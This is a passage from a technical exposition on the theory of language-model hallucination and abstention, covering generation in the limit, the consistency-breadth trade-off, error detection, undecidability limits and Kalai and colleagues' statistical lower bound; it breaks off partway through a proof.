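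For a finite number N of hypotheses, the coverage approaches 100% as the number m of examples grows. None of the examples can lie in the region where the remaining hypotheses disagree, because each of those hypotheses gives every example its correct label. If this region were large, a random sample would be unlikely to miss it. The region depends only on which hypotheses remain, so there are at most 2ᴺ possible regions. The probability that m examples all miss a given region of probability ε is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over the possible regions gives at most 2ᴺe^(−εm). If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner declines at most a share

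(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of new items. With 10 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 1%.

The learner also rarely has to abstain on some infinite collections, such as the one made up of every set {1, ..., n} and the set of all positive integers. Here it only has to abstain on numbers between the largest one labelled "inside" and the smallest one labelled "outside". After m examples, a new number can be in this gap only if it is the largest member or the smallest non-member among all m + 1 numbers drawn. At most two draws meet this condition, and each of the m + 1 draws is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of abstaining is at most 2/(m + 1), or 0.2% after 999 examples.

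For other infinite collections, however, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that coverage can stay at zero no matter how many examples the learner sees. Suppose the target contains at most one point of a line, and the learner draws random points that all lie outside the target. Any new point might still be the exception, so the learner has to decline practically every time, even though always answering "outside" would be right with probability 1. Ruling out even errors that almost never happen can therefore make a learner useless. Chow's reject rule avoids this by declining only when the probability of an error is too high.

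Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed the other model in *Knows What It Knows* (2008), with reinforcement learning in mind. An adversary may choose the questions, so they need not be a random sample. The learner either answers or says "I don't know", in which case it then sees the right answer. In the simplest version, every answer it gives must be right, and it may say "I don't know" only up to a fixed number of times.

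With a finite number of hypotheses, the learner can say "I don't know" at most one time fewer than the number of hypotheses. It does so only when the remaining hypotheses give different predictions, so the answer it then observes eliminates at least one of them, and the true hypothesis is never eliminated. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. The learner must predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With 10 patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner declines to predict at most 89 times.

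An adversary can make the learner reach the limit. Suppose the hypotheses are the thousand sets {1}, {1, 2}, ..., {1, ..., 1000}, and the last one is true. If the adversary asks whether 2 is in the set, then 3, then 4 and so on, each answer eliminates only one hypothesis, and the learner says "I don't know" 999 times. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes could instead answer with the majority of the remaining hypotheses. Each mistake would then eliminate at least half of them, so this learner would make at most 9 mistakes. Which learner is better depends on how much worse a mistake is than an abstention.

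The bound also depends on the learner finding out the right answer after each "I don't know". A chatbot usually doesn't find out the answer to a question it declines. Without the answer, the learner can't eliminate any hypotheses, so it has to decline the same question every time someone asks it.

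## Generating valid text without identifying the language

A language model only has to write correct sentences, and it can do so while being wrong about the language as a whole. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed Gold's game to match this task. They keep the list of candidates and the teacher who eventually shows every string of the target. But after each example the learner, now called a *generator*, outputs a string instead of naming a candidate. The output counts as correct if it belongs to the target and the teacher has not shown it yet. The generator succeeds *in the limit* if only finitely many of its outputs are incorrect, and nobody tells it which ones are. Every candidate must be infinite, since a generator would run out of new strings in a finite language.

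"Language Generation in the Limit" proves that one generator succeeds on every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection that we can list. This includes the collection of all regular languages, even though no single learner can identify every language in it from positive data.

One example is the collection of all arithmetic progressions of integers, some with a first term and others infinite in both directions. No learner can identify every one of these, because at any point the examples might come from a progression whose first term is the lowest number shown so far. Generating new members is still easy, because if the teacher has shown 10 and 16, then 22, 28, 34 and so on must belong to the target, whatever its step is.

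### Choosing among the candidates

A generator that uses the first candidate consistent with the data can get stuck on one that is too large, just like a learner that tries to identify the target this way. Smaller candidates are safer, but an infinite collection may have no smallest consistent candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare each candidate only with those before it in the list. At step t, their generator does the following:

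1. It takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a string the teacher has shown.
2. It marks a remaining candidate as *critical* if it lies inside every remaining candidate that comes before it.
3. It outputs the first string the teacher has not yet shown from the last critical candidate.

Suppose the candidates are, in order, all positive integers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4. The target is the even numbers, and the teacher shows 4, 8, 12 and 2.

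| Step | Teacher shows | Last critical candidate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | all positive integers | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 8 | even numbers | 2 (right) |
| 3 | 12 | multiples of 4 | 16 (right) |
| 4 | 2 | even numbers | 6 (right) |

At step 1 the generator considers only the first candidate, which is too large, and it makes a mistake. At step 3 its guess about the language is wrong again, this time because it is too small, but its output of 16 is valid because every multiple of 4 is even. If the teacher withheld 2 for a million steps, the generator would output multiples of 4 for that whole time without another error.

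To see why this works in general, suppose the target is hundredth in the list. Some of the 99 candidates before it may be missing strings that the target contains, and the generator discards each of these candidates once one of its missing strings appears. After that, every earlier candidate that remains contains the whole target, so the target is critical. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of the target. So once the generator is also considering at least the first 100 candidates, the last critical one is either the target or a subset of it, and all its strings are valid. The generator never determines that the target is hundredth, and it may keep switching candidates forever.

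A program may be unable to decide whether one infinite language is a subset of another, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare candidates only on the first m strings of a fixed ordering. They increase m until the last candidate that appears critical contains the m-th string, then output that string. The search always ends because increasing m can only remove critical candidates, and the last one that remains is infinite, so it must contain a later string.

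They also prove a version with prompts, in which the generator must complete a given opening into a new valid string. The result holds for every countable collection of languages, provided each prompt has arbitrarily long valid continuations in every candidate language. The generator therefore can't simply avoid a difficult subject, but it can still be uninformative. For example, if the prompt is "Kalai was born", the continuation "on a day of the year" is valid.

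### Eventually right and never wrong

For a finite collection, a generator that may abstain can avoid all errors. In the example above, every multiple of 4 belongs to all three candidates, so a generator that outputs only multiples of 4 makes no errors, even before it sees any data.

With other finite collections, the generator may have to wait. Suppose there are two candidates, the even numbers and the set of 2, 4 and all the odd numbers. If the teacher has shown only 2, the generator can safely output 4, which is in both sets. Once the teacher has shown both 2 and 4, no unseen number is in both sets, so the generator has to abstain until the teacher shows a third number, which determines the target.

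Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the number of examples the generator needs has a bound that depends only on the collection. Let m be the largest number of strings shared by any group of candidates that has only finitely many strings in common. After m + 1 different examples, the candidates still consistent with the data share at least those m + 1 strings, so they share infinitely many. The generator can then output these shared strings forever without error.

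With infinite collections, avoiding all errors can be much harder than making only finitely many. Take all the sets of positive integers that miss only finitely many numbers. No learner can identify every set in this collection, because none of the sets has a tell-tale. If we propose a finite subset of one of these sets as its tell-tale, we can remove some other number from the set and get a smaller set in the collection that still contains the subset.

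Generating in the limit is simple, however, because the generator can always output a number larger than any that it or the teacher has mentioned. If the target is every number except 13 and 200, the generator can output each of those at most once, so it makes at most two errors. In general, it never makes more errors than there are missing numbers.

If no errors are allowed, the generator has to abstain forever, because whatever the teacher has shown, and whatever new number n the generator could output, the target might be every positive integer except n. The generator has to abstain even if the target is the set of all positive integers, when any answer would have been right.

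Abstention therefore doesn't help a generator on this collection if its outputs must be certain to be valid. If a few errors are allowed, a generator can do the task, but neither the generator nor an observer can determine when it has made its last error.

### The price of breadth

The generator in the example produced valid numbers at step 3 by restricting itself to the multiples of 4. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that, in general, their generator may limit its output to thinner and thinner parts of the target. They asked whether a generator could avoid errors and still cover the whole language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answer that for most collections a generator can't do both.

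Kalavasis and colleagues treat a trained generator as a probability distribution over strings. The generator is *consistent* if, as the training data grow, the probability that the set of strings it can output contains only new strings of the target approaches 1. It has *breadth* if the probability that this set contains all the new strings of the target approaches 1. An error is any output outside the target. The training data contain no falsehoods, and they do not count a falsehood copied from training text as a hallucination.

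The sets that miss finitely many numbers show why it is hard to have both properties. Suppose the teacher shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, but holds back 1. The target could be every number except 1, so the generator must at some point become unable to output 1. When it does, the teacher shows 1 and holds back the next number it has not yet shown, while continuing with the rest. There are two possibilities:

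- At some stage, the generator never stops being able to output the number the teacher is holding back. The teacher then holds it back forever, and the generator can always make an error.
- Otherwise, the teacher eventually shows every number, so the target is all positive integers. But the generator was infinitely often unable to output a valid new number.

The generator must therefore either err or omit something, and it can't leave this behind after finitely many steps.

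The general theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers every collection that no learner can identify in the limit. It applies to generators for which a program can decide whether the generator can output a given string. No such program exists for some generators, but Kalavasis and colleagues prove that one exists for any generator that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each token. Language models work this way, including those that call other software as they write.

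Under this condition, a generator with consistency and breadth could replace Gold's informant. We label a string as belonging to the target if the teacher has shown it or the generator can output it. Once the generator covers exactly the right strings, every label is correct, and a learner can use the labels to identify the target. So if no learner can identify the collection, no such generator exists.

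If breadth isn't required, some generator succeeds on every countable collection, and the probability that it can output anything invalid falls exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the unknown distribution of the examples, so we can't say in advance how many are enough. If a learner can identify the collection, a generator can also have breadth, and its probability of failure falls almost exponentially. Allowing the generator to omit finitely many strings doesn't make breadth easier to achieve, at least for generators of the kind described that eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs.

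Omission resembles lower coverage. A model that declines 30 questions in 100 makes fewer errors partly because it withholds some true answers, and a consistent generator without breadth also has true statements it can't produce. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model must hallucinate, because the model can omit truths instead, for example by abstaining. The comparison is inexact because users choose what to ask a chatbot and notice when it declines, whereas a generator selects its own output and nobody sees what it leaves out.

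The theorem also does not imply that the omissions must be large. Another measure, *density*, is the share of the target's strings, taken in a fixed order, that the generator outputs at some point. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report that the density of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can be 0, but that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei achieves at least 1/2 on every countable collection while making only finitely many errors. No generator can guarantee more than 1/2, even with only one candidate language, because it is not allowed to output strings the teacher has already shown, and the teacher can show half of the target's strings before the generator outputs them.

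Density is an easier standard to meet than breadth because it counts everything the generator outputs over the whole game, while breadth concerns what the generator can output at a single stage of its training.

### Errors that never stop

Real language models keep making errors, so several papers from 2026 allow infinitely many and limit how often they occur. Panigrahi and colleagues say that a generator *β-generates* a collection if, for every target and every order of examples, at most a share β of its outputs are wrong in the long run. The teacher must show a new string at every step. If β is 0, the generator may still make infinitely many errors, as long as their share of its outputs shrinks to 0.

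A countable collection never requires infinitely many errors, so their hierarchy of error rates concerns collections too large to arrange in a list. They prove that some of these collections can be generated with an error rate of 0 but not with finitely many errors. They also prove that for every β above 0, some collection has β as its lowest achievable error rate.

The example for the rate of 0 is an infinite tree in which every node has two children. The root holds one string, its children hold two each, its grandchildren three each, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. When the teacher shows a string from some node, every other string at that node must also belong to the target, so the generator outputs one the teacher has not shown. If none are left, it has to guess, and the teacher can make the guess wrong by continuing down a branch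 that doesn't contain the guessed string.

Such guesses become rare because the nodes get larger. The teacher needs at least 1 + 2 + ... + m strings to use up m nodes, so it can force at most 140 errors in the first 10,000 steps, or 1.4%.

In this game the generator must output something at every step. If it could abstain, it could avoid all errors on this collection, because it can detect exactly when it has no safe string left. It would abstain in at most 1.4% of the first 10,000 steps, and the share would approach 0. Abstentions would replace errors in the same way on the collections that Panigrahi and colleagues construct for higher values of β.

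The collection of all infinite sets of positive integers is the other extreme. The teacher can always show a number larger than any that it or the generator has mentioned, which makes every output wrong. A generator that always answers may never be correct, so it does no better than one that always abstains.

Errors can also increase breadth. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) study countable collections and let the teacher hide part of the target forever. *Precision* is the long-run share of the generator's outputs that are valid, and *recall* is the share of the target that it eventually outputs, which is nearly the same as density. At most steps, their generator avoids risking an invalid string. At rare exploration steps, such as steps 2, 4, 8 and 16, it outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings,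 whether or not that string is valid. These steps are rare enough to keep precision at 100%, but they let the generator eventually output every target string that the teacher hides.

Suppose the teacher reveals a steady 10% of the target. Without exploration, the best possible guarantee is a recall of 5%, half of what the teacher reveals. With exploration, recall is at least 90%. If the teacher reveals everything, exploration does not improve on the existing guarantee of 50%. Strauss and colleagues also prove that if some fixed share of outputs, however small, may repeat strings the teacher has shown, both precision and recall can reach 100%.

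These guarantees give little indication of how long the process takes. If the generator explores at steps that are powers of 2, it reaches the hundredth string on its list at step 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. If it instead explores at steps 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, it reaches that string at about step 10,000.

Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) study this problem with deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. They rank the target language's strings by plausibility and credit the generator only for strings it outputs in time. For some collections of languages, a generator that makes only finitely many errors can't guarantee a density above 0, however generous the deadlines.

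The proof uses a chain of growing languages, each a negligible part of their union. For example, the j-th language could contain the powers of 2 and all the positive integers up to j, so the union contains every positive integer. The teacher shows examples from one language in the chain for a very long time. A generator that avoids errors has to stay within that language, so it misses the deadlines for nearly everything else in the union.

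A randomised generator can achieve a density of 1/2 if its error rate only has to approach 0 and the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. For example, suppose the string at rank i is due by step i². Ganju and colleagues show that density falls to 0 on some collection if the error rate declines faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. Any slower decline towards 0 is enough for a density of 1/2. If the deadlines grow only linearly with rank, allowing errors at a rate that approaches 0 doesn't help.

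The generator of Strauss and colleagues schedules its own exploration steps, so it could label the outputs of those steps as guesses. A false output labelled as a guess is not a hallucination as defined here, because it is not a definite answer. The generator's definite outputs would then contain only finitely many errors, and recall would stay the same. These results therefore need not be read as a case for tolerating hallucinations.

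### Deciding whether a model errs

We might train a separate program to find a generator's errors instead of training the generator to avoid them. Karbasi and colleagues proved that if the program's only examples are true statements, this is exactly as hard as identifying the target language. Their detector is also allowed to check whether the generator can output a particular string.

Given a learner that identifies the target language, a detector can check the model against the learner's current guess. It can't test every string at once, so at step t it tests only the first t strings in a list of all strings. Once the guess is permanently correct, a model without errors passes every test, and if the model has an error, the detector finds it after finitely many steps.

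For example, suppose the target is the even numbers and the model outputs the multiples of 6. After the teacher has shown only 4, 8 and 12, a learner might guess the multiples of 4. The detector then reports an error, because 6 is not a multiple of 4. When the teacher shows 2, the learner changes its guess to the even numbers, and the detector no longer reports an error.

In the other direction, a learner uses the detector to test each candidate as if it were a model. At step t, it considers the first t candidates and chooses the first one that fits the data and passes the detector's test.

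With the same target, the data eventually rule out the multiples of 4. The data never rule out the set of all positive integers, but the detector eventually flags it because it contains odd numbers. That leaves the even numbers, which the learner settles on once the detector permanently stops flagging them.

With labelled examples, detection is possible for every countable collection, because the detector can wait for an example labelled false that the model can output. The detector never flags an error-free model, but it can never confirm that a model is free of errors. It doesn't use the list of candidates, so it would work even if the possible targets were unknown.

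The detector gives only a yes-or-no answer about the model as a whole. We already know that answer for current chatbots, because they all make some errors. It would be more useful to learn how often a model errs or which of its statements are false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if the density of errors exceeds some threshold.

### Learning to abstain from text and from corrections

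A model that withheld every false statement it would otherwise make, but no true ones, could output the whole target and nothing else, so it would have both consistency and breadth. By the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, a model can learn to do this from true text alone only if the collection is identifiable. For other countable collections, a model that learns only from text can still make only finitely many errors, but it will then sometimes withhold true statements.

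Labelled examples remove this obstacle. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that they make consistency and breadth possible together for every countable collection. Like Karbasi and colleagues, they see this as support for human feedback in post-training. The theorems give good reason to expect corrections to teach a model something that more true text would not, because a single falsehood labelled as false can show that the model has learned too large a language.

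Human feedback is in one respect better targeted than the labels in the theorems, because raters usually judge text that a model has produced. Gold's informant labels every possible string, including many that no model would write. The detector only needs a label on a falsehood that the model can output, and raters are more likely to come across one.

The analogy is loose in other ways besides the small number of labels and the mistakes in them. Raters often choose the better of two answers, which doesn't establish that either one is true. A rater who can't check the facts may also prefer a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know".

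The biggest difference is in how the learner uses a correction. In the proofs, the detector can wait for the label of whichever string matters, since the informant eventually supplies it. Developers can't label every date that a model might give for every person's birthday, so they have to hope that after enough corrections about some people, the model will also abstain on others whose birthdays it doesn't know. To do that, the model needs some signal that separates the facts it has learned from the claims it is making up. These theorems don't guarantee that a language model has such a signal, or that training would make it act on one.

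## Undecidable questions: what a model that may abstain can still not do

Most of the generation theorems concern learners that see only true text. Xu and colleagues give their model more help by training it on questions paired with right answers. They still prove that every model fails on some question, but their proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If abstention doesn't count as an error, a different limit remains, which comes from problems that no computer program can solve.

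### Right answers chosen to contradict the model

We can list all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A function f gives each question its one right answer, and f is *computable*, meaning some program can calculate it. The model trains on the pairs (s₀, f(s₀)), (s₁, f(s₁)) and so on, and each pair puts it in a new state. Every state is a program that always finishes and outputs something.

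Xu and colleagues say a model hallucinates only if every state it passes through disagrees with f on at least one question, so early mistakes don't matter if the model eventually reaches a state that makes none. For example, if f answers "no" to all but finitely many questions, a model that memorises its examples and otherwise says "no" doesn't hallucinate.

To defeat a particular model, we choose f one question at a time. We ask the untrained model the question s₀ and let f(s₀) be anything other than its reply. We train the model on that pair, ask it s₁, and again let the right answer be something other than its reply. Continuing this way makes the model wrong about the next question at every stage, so none of its states agrees with f. The function is computable because a program can calculate it by following these steps. Xu and colleagues note that this theorem resembles one of Gold's.

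A single function can also differ from every model in a list. We put all the states of all the models in one list and let f(sₖ) differ from the k-th state's reply to sₖ. The definition isn't circular, because the ordering that Xu and colleagues use ensures that the k-th state has trained only on questions before sₖ. In a table with a row for each state and a column for each question, f contradicts the entries on the diagonal, as in Georg Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. If f(sₖ) instead differs from the replies of all the first k states, each state is wrong about all but finitely many questions.

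The proof works only if f can be any computable function. Xu and colleagues also show that if f must come from a list of computable functions that a program can produce, some model learns every f in the list without hallucinating. The model can use the strategy that succeeds with Gold's informant, of picking the first function in the list that agrees with all the examples.

### If "I don't know" is not an error

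If the model replies "I don't know" to s₅, the construction makes some other string the right answer. If abstentions don't count as errors, the theorem is false, because a model that always abstains makes no errors for any f. The construction then shows only that any definite answer to an unseen question is wrong for some f.

Xu and colleagues scored abstention more generously in one of their experiments. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, examples of an unfamiliar ordering of strings, then asked about strings not in the examples. A model could have passed by answering "unknown" every time, but none did. Some answered "unknown" when asked whether x came before y but "true" when asked whether y came before x.

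The argument from the theorem to real models is also weak. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable in practice because their formal world is part of the real one. But they construct f from the model's own replies, and the proof gives no reason to think the facts people ask about follow such a function. A stronger argument would use questions whose answers are fixed in advance and that no program can answer correctly in every case.

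### Running a program for k steps

A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no program gives the right answer in every case. Alan Turing found such problems in 1936. One example is the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a system answers "halts" or "runs forever" for every program. We can write a program that runs the system on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the system predicts, so the system is wrong about that program.

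A system that may abstain can avoid all errors by running the program for k steps, answering "halts" if the program stops in that time, and otherwise answering "I don't know". Each "halts" is correct because the program has already stopped.

Suppose each program starts from a given number and repeatedly halves an even number or replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1, stopping when it reaches 1. Each halving or replacement is one step. For the starting numbers from 1 to 30, the system answers in 15 cases if k is 10. If k is 25, it answers in 29 cases and abstains only on 27, which takes 111 steps.

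Raising k keeps every answer the system could already give and adds new ones, but no k is enough for all programs, because a program can always count to k + 1 before it stops. The system also can't calculate a large enough k from the program's text. If it could, it would know that any program still running after k steps would run forever, and so it could solve the halting problem.

This system never answers "runs forever", even for a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself. We can add a rule that gives this answer whenever a program returns to an exact earlier state, since it must then repeat the same steps forever. Other rules can increase coverage further without causing errors. But no set of rules can make the system both avoid errors and answer "halts" for every program that halts. If one did, we could conclude from any other reply that the program runs forever, which again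 would solve the halting problem.

### Imamura's coverage theorem

Imamura (2026) states the limit in a general form in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*. A system here is a function that answers every question with Yes, No or Abstain. It is *sound* if no Yes or No is wrong, and it *covers* a set of questions if it answers Yes or No to all of them. A system that always abstains is sound but covers no questions, so the problem is how much a sound system can cover.

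The theorem uses two sets, A and B, with no members in common. A set *separates* A from B if it contains all of A and none of B. The two sets are *computably inseparable* if no program can decide membership in any set that separates them. Imamura chooses A and B that are computably inseparable, even though a program can list the members of each. The system has to say whether a given item belongs to S, a fixed set that separates A from B.

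He proves that no program can be sound on these questions and also cover A and B. If such a program existed, the set of items for which it replies Yes would contain every member of A, where the right reply is Yes, and no member of B, where the right reply is No. This set would therefore separate A from B, and we could decide whether an item belongs to it by running the program. That contradicts the assumption that A and B are inseparable.

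For an example of inseparable sets, let A be the set of programs that print 0 when given their own code as input, and B the set of those that print 1. Suppose a system replied Yes for every program in A and No for every program in B. We could then write a program p that passes its input to the system and prints 1 if the reply is Yes and 0 otherwise. If the system replies Yes when p is given its own code, p prints 1 and belongs to B, so the reply should have been No. If the system replies No or Abstain, p prints 0 and belongs to A, so the reply should have been Yes.

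If the system abstains on p, it makes no error but leaves a gap in its coverage, even though anyone can find the right answer by running p. The proof doesn't depend on what the system replies outside A and B, so letting it make mistakes there would not help.

Imamura's main example comes from arithmetic. It starts with a consistent set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Let A be the set of sentences the axioms prove, such as "there are infinitely many primes", and B the set of sentences they refute, such as "7 is even". Gödel showed that some sentences belong to neither set. Raymond Smullyan proved in 1958 that A and B are computably inseparable, so no program can answer Yes to every provable sentence, No to every refutable one, and give some answer, even "I don't know", to every other sentence.

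A program can search through all possible proofs, replying Yes if it finds a proof of the sentence and No if it finds a proof of its negation. It will eventually answer every sentence in A or B. But if the sentence is in neither set, the search never ends, so the program never abstains. If it instead abstains after k steps, it will also abstain on some sentences whose proofs take longer to find. No program can answer every sentence in A or B and abstain on all the others.

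Imamura distinguishes running forever from abstaining, since a user who is still waiting has no reply. He also proves that for some harder pairs of sets, even a sound system that may run forever on some questions cannot cover both.

He claims "no new theorem of computability theory" and describes his result as an immediate consequence of known facts about inseparable sets. The errors of a system that must always answer are an even older consequence of undecidability. The note's contribution is to show that abstention changes the problem from avoiding errors to coverage.

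### A question that a trusted system has to decline

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and *trusted* if people assume it is accurate. They use self-reference to build a question that people can answer but a system with both properties can't.

In the simplest version of their argument, Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that queries the system about whether this same program always stops. If the system outputs yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system can't output yes, because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines. They conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to solve every problem that a person can provably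 solve.

Developers could train a new version of the system to answer this question, but there would be a similar question about the new version. Random replies don't help either, since an accurate system must have zero probability of saying yes. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of their result that only requires the probability that the system says "halts" to be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. Even then, the system always abstains on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

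The same argument applies to people. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and consider the sentence "Alice will never say that this sentence is true". Alice can't say that it is true, although everybody who trusts her can see that it is. So the result doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that showing this is not their aim.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

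Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, look for unavoidable errors on problems that a program can solve. They call a system *consistently reasoning* if it always replies and, whenever it answers one description of a problem correctly, it answers each equivalent description either correctly or with "I don't know".

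In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver the drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The system has to minimise the total treatment time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the best plan is to use only the second treatment, for 2 seconds. In general, using only the faster treatment is best, and if the rates are equal, any split is equally good.

The difficulty comes from how a question may describe the rates. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues let a question give a number as a program that calculates it to any desired precision. One question might give a rate as "1/2", while another gives a program that prints 0.4999... with as many nines as we ask for. If two such programs agree to a million digits, the rates may be equal or may differ at the next digit.

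Suppose each problem has only one possible description, and only one problem in the collection has equal rates. A system can then store that problem's description with a right answer. For every other description, it calculates digits of the rates until it finds a difference. It never gives a wrong answer, but if the problem with equal rates could also be described in a way the system hasn't stored, it may run forever on that description.

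Bastounis and colleagues prove that if a system has to answer every description, it gives infinitely many wrong answers. Roughly, we can make it answer wrongly by writing programs for the two rates that simulate the system on the question it is being asked. The programs produce matching digits until the simulated system answers, then change the later digits so that the answer is wrong. The question has to contain the system's code, plus at most about 3,300 other characters if we write it in MATLAB.

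Abstention solves this problem if the system also has a time limit. The system compares digits until the time runs out. If it has found a difference, it gives the right answer with a proof, and otherwise it says "I don't know". For any two different rates, a long enough limit leads to an answer. If the rates are equal, the system always abstains, even though any split would have been right. Bastounis and colleagues prove that without a time limit, no system that is never wrong can abstain on exactly the problems with equal rates. They conclude that a trustworthy system, meaning one that is never wrong, must be able to say "I don't know" if it reasons consistently.

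Their broader claims about human-like intelligence are less convincing. They introduce consistent reasoning with ordinary paraphrases, such as two ways of asking whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm. A program can compare these heights exactly, however the question is worded. The theorem depends on numbers that are specified only by programs, so it doesn't explain why a chatbot might answer two ordinary wordings differently.

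The claim that such a system cannot be "almost sure" also depends on what "almost sure" means. Bastounis and colleagues consider a randomized checker that has to detect the system's errors. If the checker is right with probability above 1/2 on every input in some collection, they can convert it into one that is always right on that collection. Hansen (2026), one of the paper's authors, extends the idea to superintelligence in a talk abstract, saying that a system that is more than 50% sure can rewrite itself to become 100% certain. But the theorem requires a probability above 1/2 on every input, so it doesn't rule out a checker that is right about 99% of the questions people ask and wrong about the rest.

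### How far the worst cases reach

Many subjects are decidable, and Imamura's obstacle doesn't arise there. His two examples are Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, and the theory of real closed fields, which covers the algebra of the real numbers. In both, an algorithm can settle every question. He adds that this doesn't determine whether a deployed language model will answer those questions correctly.

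Any finite set of yes-or-no questions is decidable too, because a program can store the answers in a table. Bastounis and colleagues reply that a system with human-level intelligence can't limit the length of the questions it accepts, since a person could in principle scroll through a question of any length. This doesn't make their counterexamples likely in practice, because a question that contained the whole code of a chatbot with billions of parameters would be billions of characters long. They point out that the question would only need to contain the part of the code that handles arithmetic, and that systems will typically also fail on much shorter questions, but they don't estimate how often.

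A decidable question can still take too long to answer. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which current models must fail, because the time it requires grows doubly exponentially with the length of the question. Panigrahy and Sharan consider whether a program stops within T steps, which is decidable because we can run it for T steps. They show that for any accurate system, there is a program that provably doesn't stop within T steps, but the system must answer "I don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. In both cases the system can abstain when it runs out of time, so it isn't forced to state a falsehood.

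None of these theorems gives an error rate for ordinary questions. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never err in use. Suppose users ask the first question on a list with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that gets the first twenty questions right and all the rest wrong would err about once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* proves that, with enough training data of sufficient quality, the probability of a hallucination can be made negligible even though infinitely many inputs still cause one. It argues that undecidability and diagonal arguments therefore can't explain the errors of real models.

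The experiments of Xu and colleagues support this view. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they asked the same five models for the fifth character of a string. A program can do this easily, and by their positive theorem some model can learn to do it without hallucinating. All five models failed when the string had 256 characters. The birthday that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times is no harder to compute, since a program only has to look it up. To explain such errors, we need to consider how models learn facts from text, which the statistical lower bound addresses.

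## The statistical lower bound on errors after pretraining

The same kind of model can suggest the next word on a phone keyboard and run a chatbot, but a good prediction isn't always a true statement. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a named place last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so the keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a chatbot makes up a plausible sentence of this kind, it is almost certainly false.

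Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts well in the sense of being calibrated must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training text contains none. They add that post-training can reduce this rate but makes the model less calibrated. With Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, they later derived the result from a more general theorem that also covers prompts and abstentions.

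### Turning a model into a classifier

The general theorem relates two tasks, generating valid text and deciding whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can also do the second task, and that a model that does this badly must also generate errors unless it is poorly calibrated.

The setting is a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The sizes of these sets are |V| and |E|. The source of the training text produces a text x with probability p(x) and never produces an error. After training, the model produces x with probability q(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

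To test the model as a classifier, we toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, we draw a valid text from the source. If it lands tails, we pick an error uniformly at random. We classify the text as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and as invalid otherwise. The misclassification rate, m, is the probability that this classification is wrong.

For example, suppose every text has the form "X was born on D", with 1,000 possible people and 365 possible dates. There are then 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors, and each person appears equally often in the source. The training text covers 800 of the people. The model has learned their birthdays and gives each true statement about them a probability of 1/1,000. The other 200 people appear just as often in its output, but the model spreads the probability for each person evenly over all dates, so each statement about them has a probability of 1/365,000.

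The threshold is 1/364,000, so the classifier accepts the 800 statements the model has learned and rejects all others. Its only mistakes are rejecting the 200 true birthdays missing from the training text. These make up 20% of the valid texts and therefore 10% of the test, so m is 0.1. The model is wrong almost every time it writes about one of those 200 people, which gives an error rate of 19.9%, about twice m.

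Theorem 1 of Kalai and colleagues states the relationship in general:

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In the example it is 1/364, or about 0.3%. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model is calibrated. It is the absolute difference between the probability that the model produces a text the classifier accepts and the probability that the source does. In the example both probabilities are 80%, so δ is 0, and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%.

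The inequality holds for any model and any error-free source. To prove it, we consider the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **It accepts an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model produces any accepted text with a probability above 1/|E|, so these texts add at least twice as much to err as to m.
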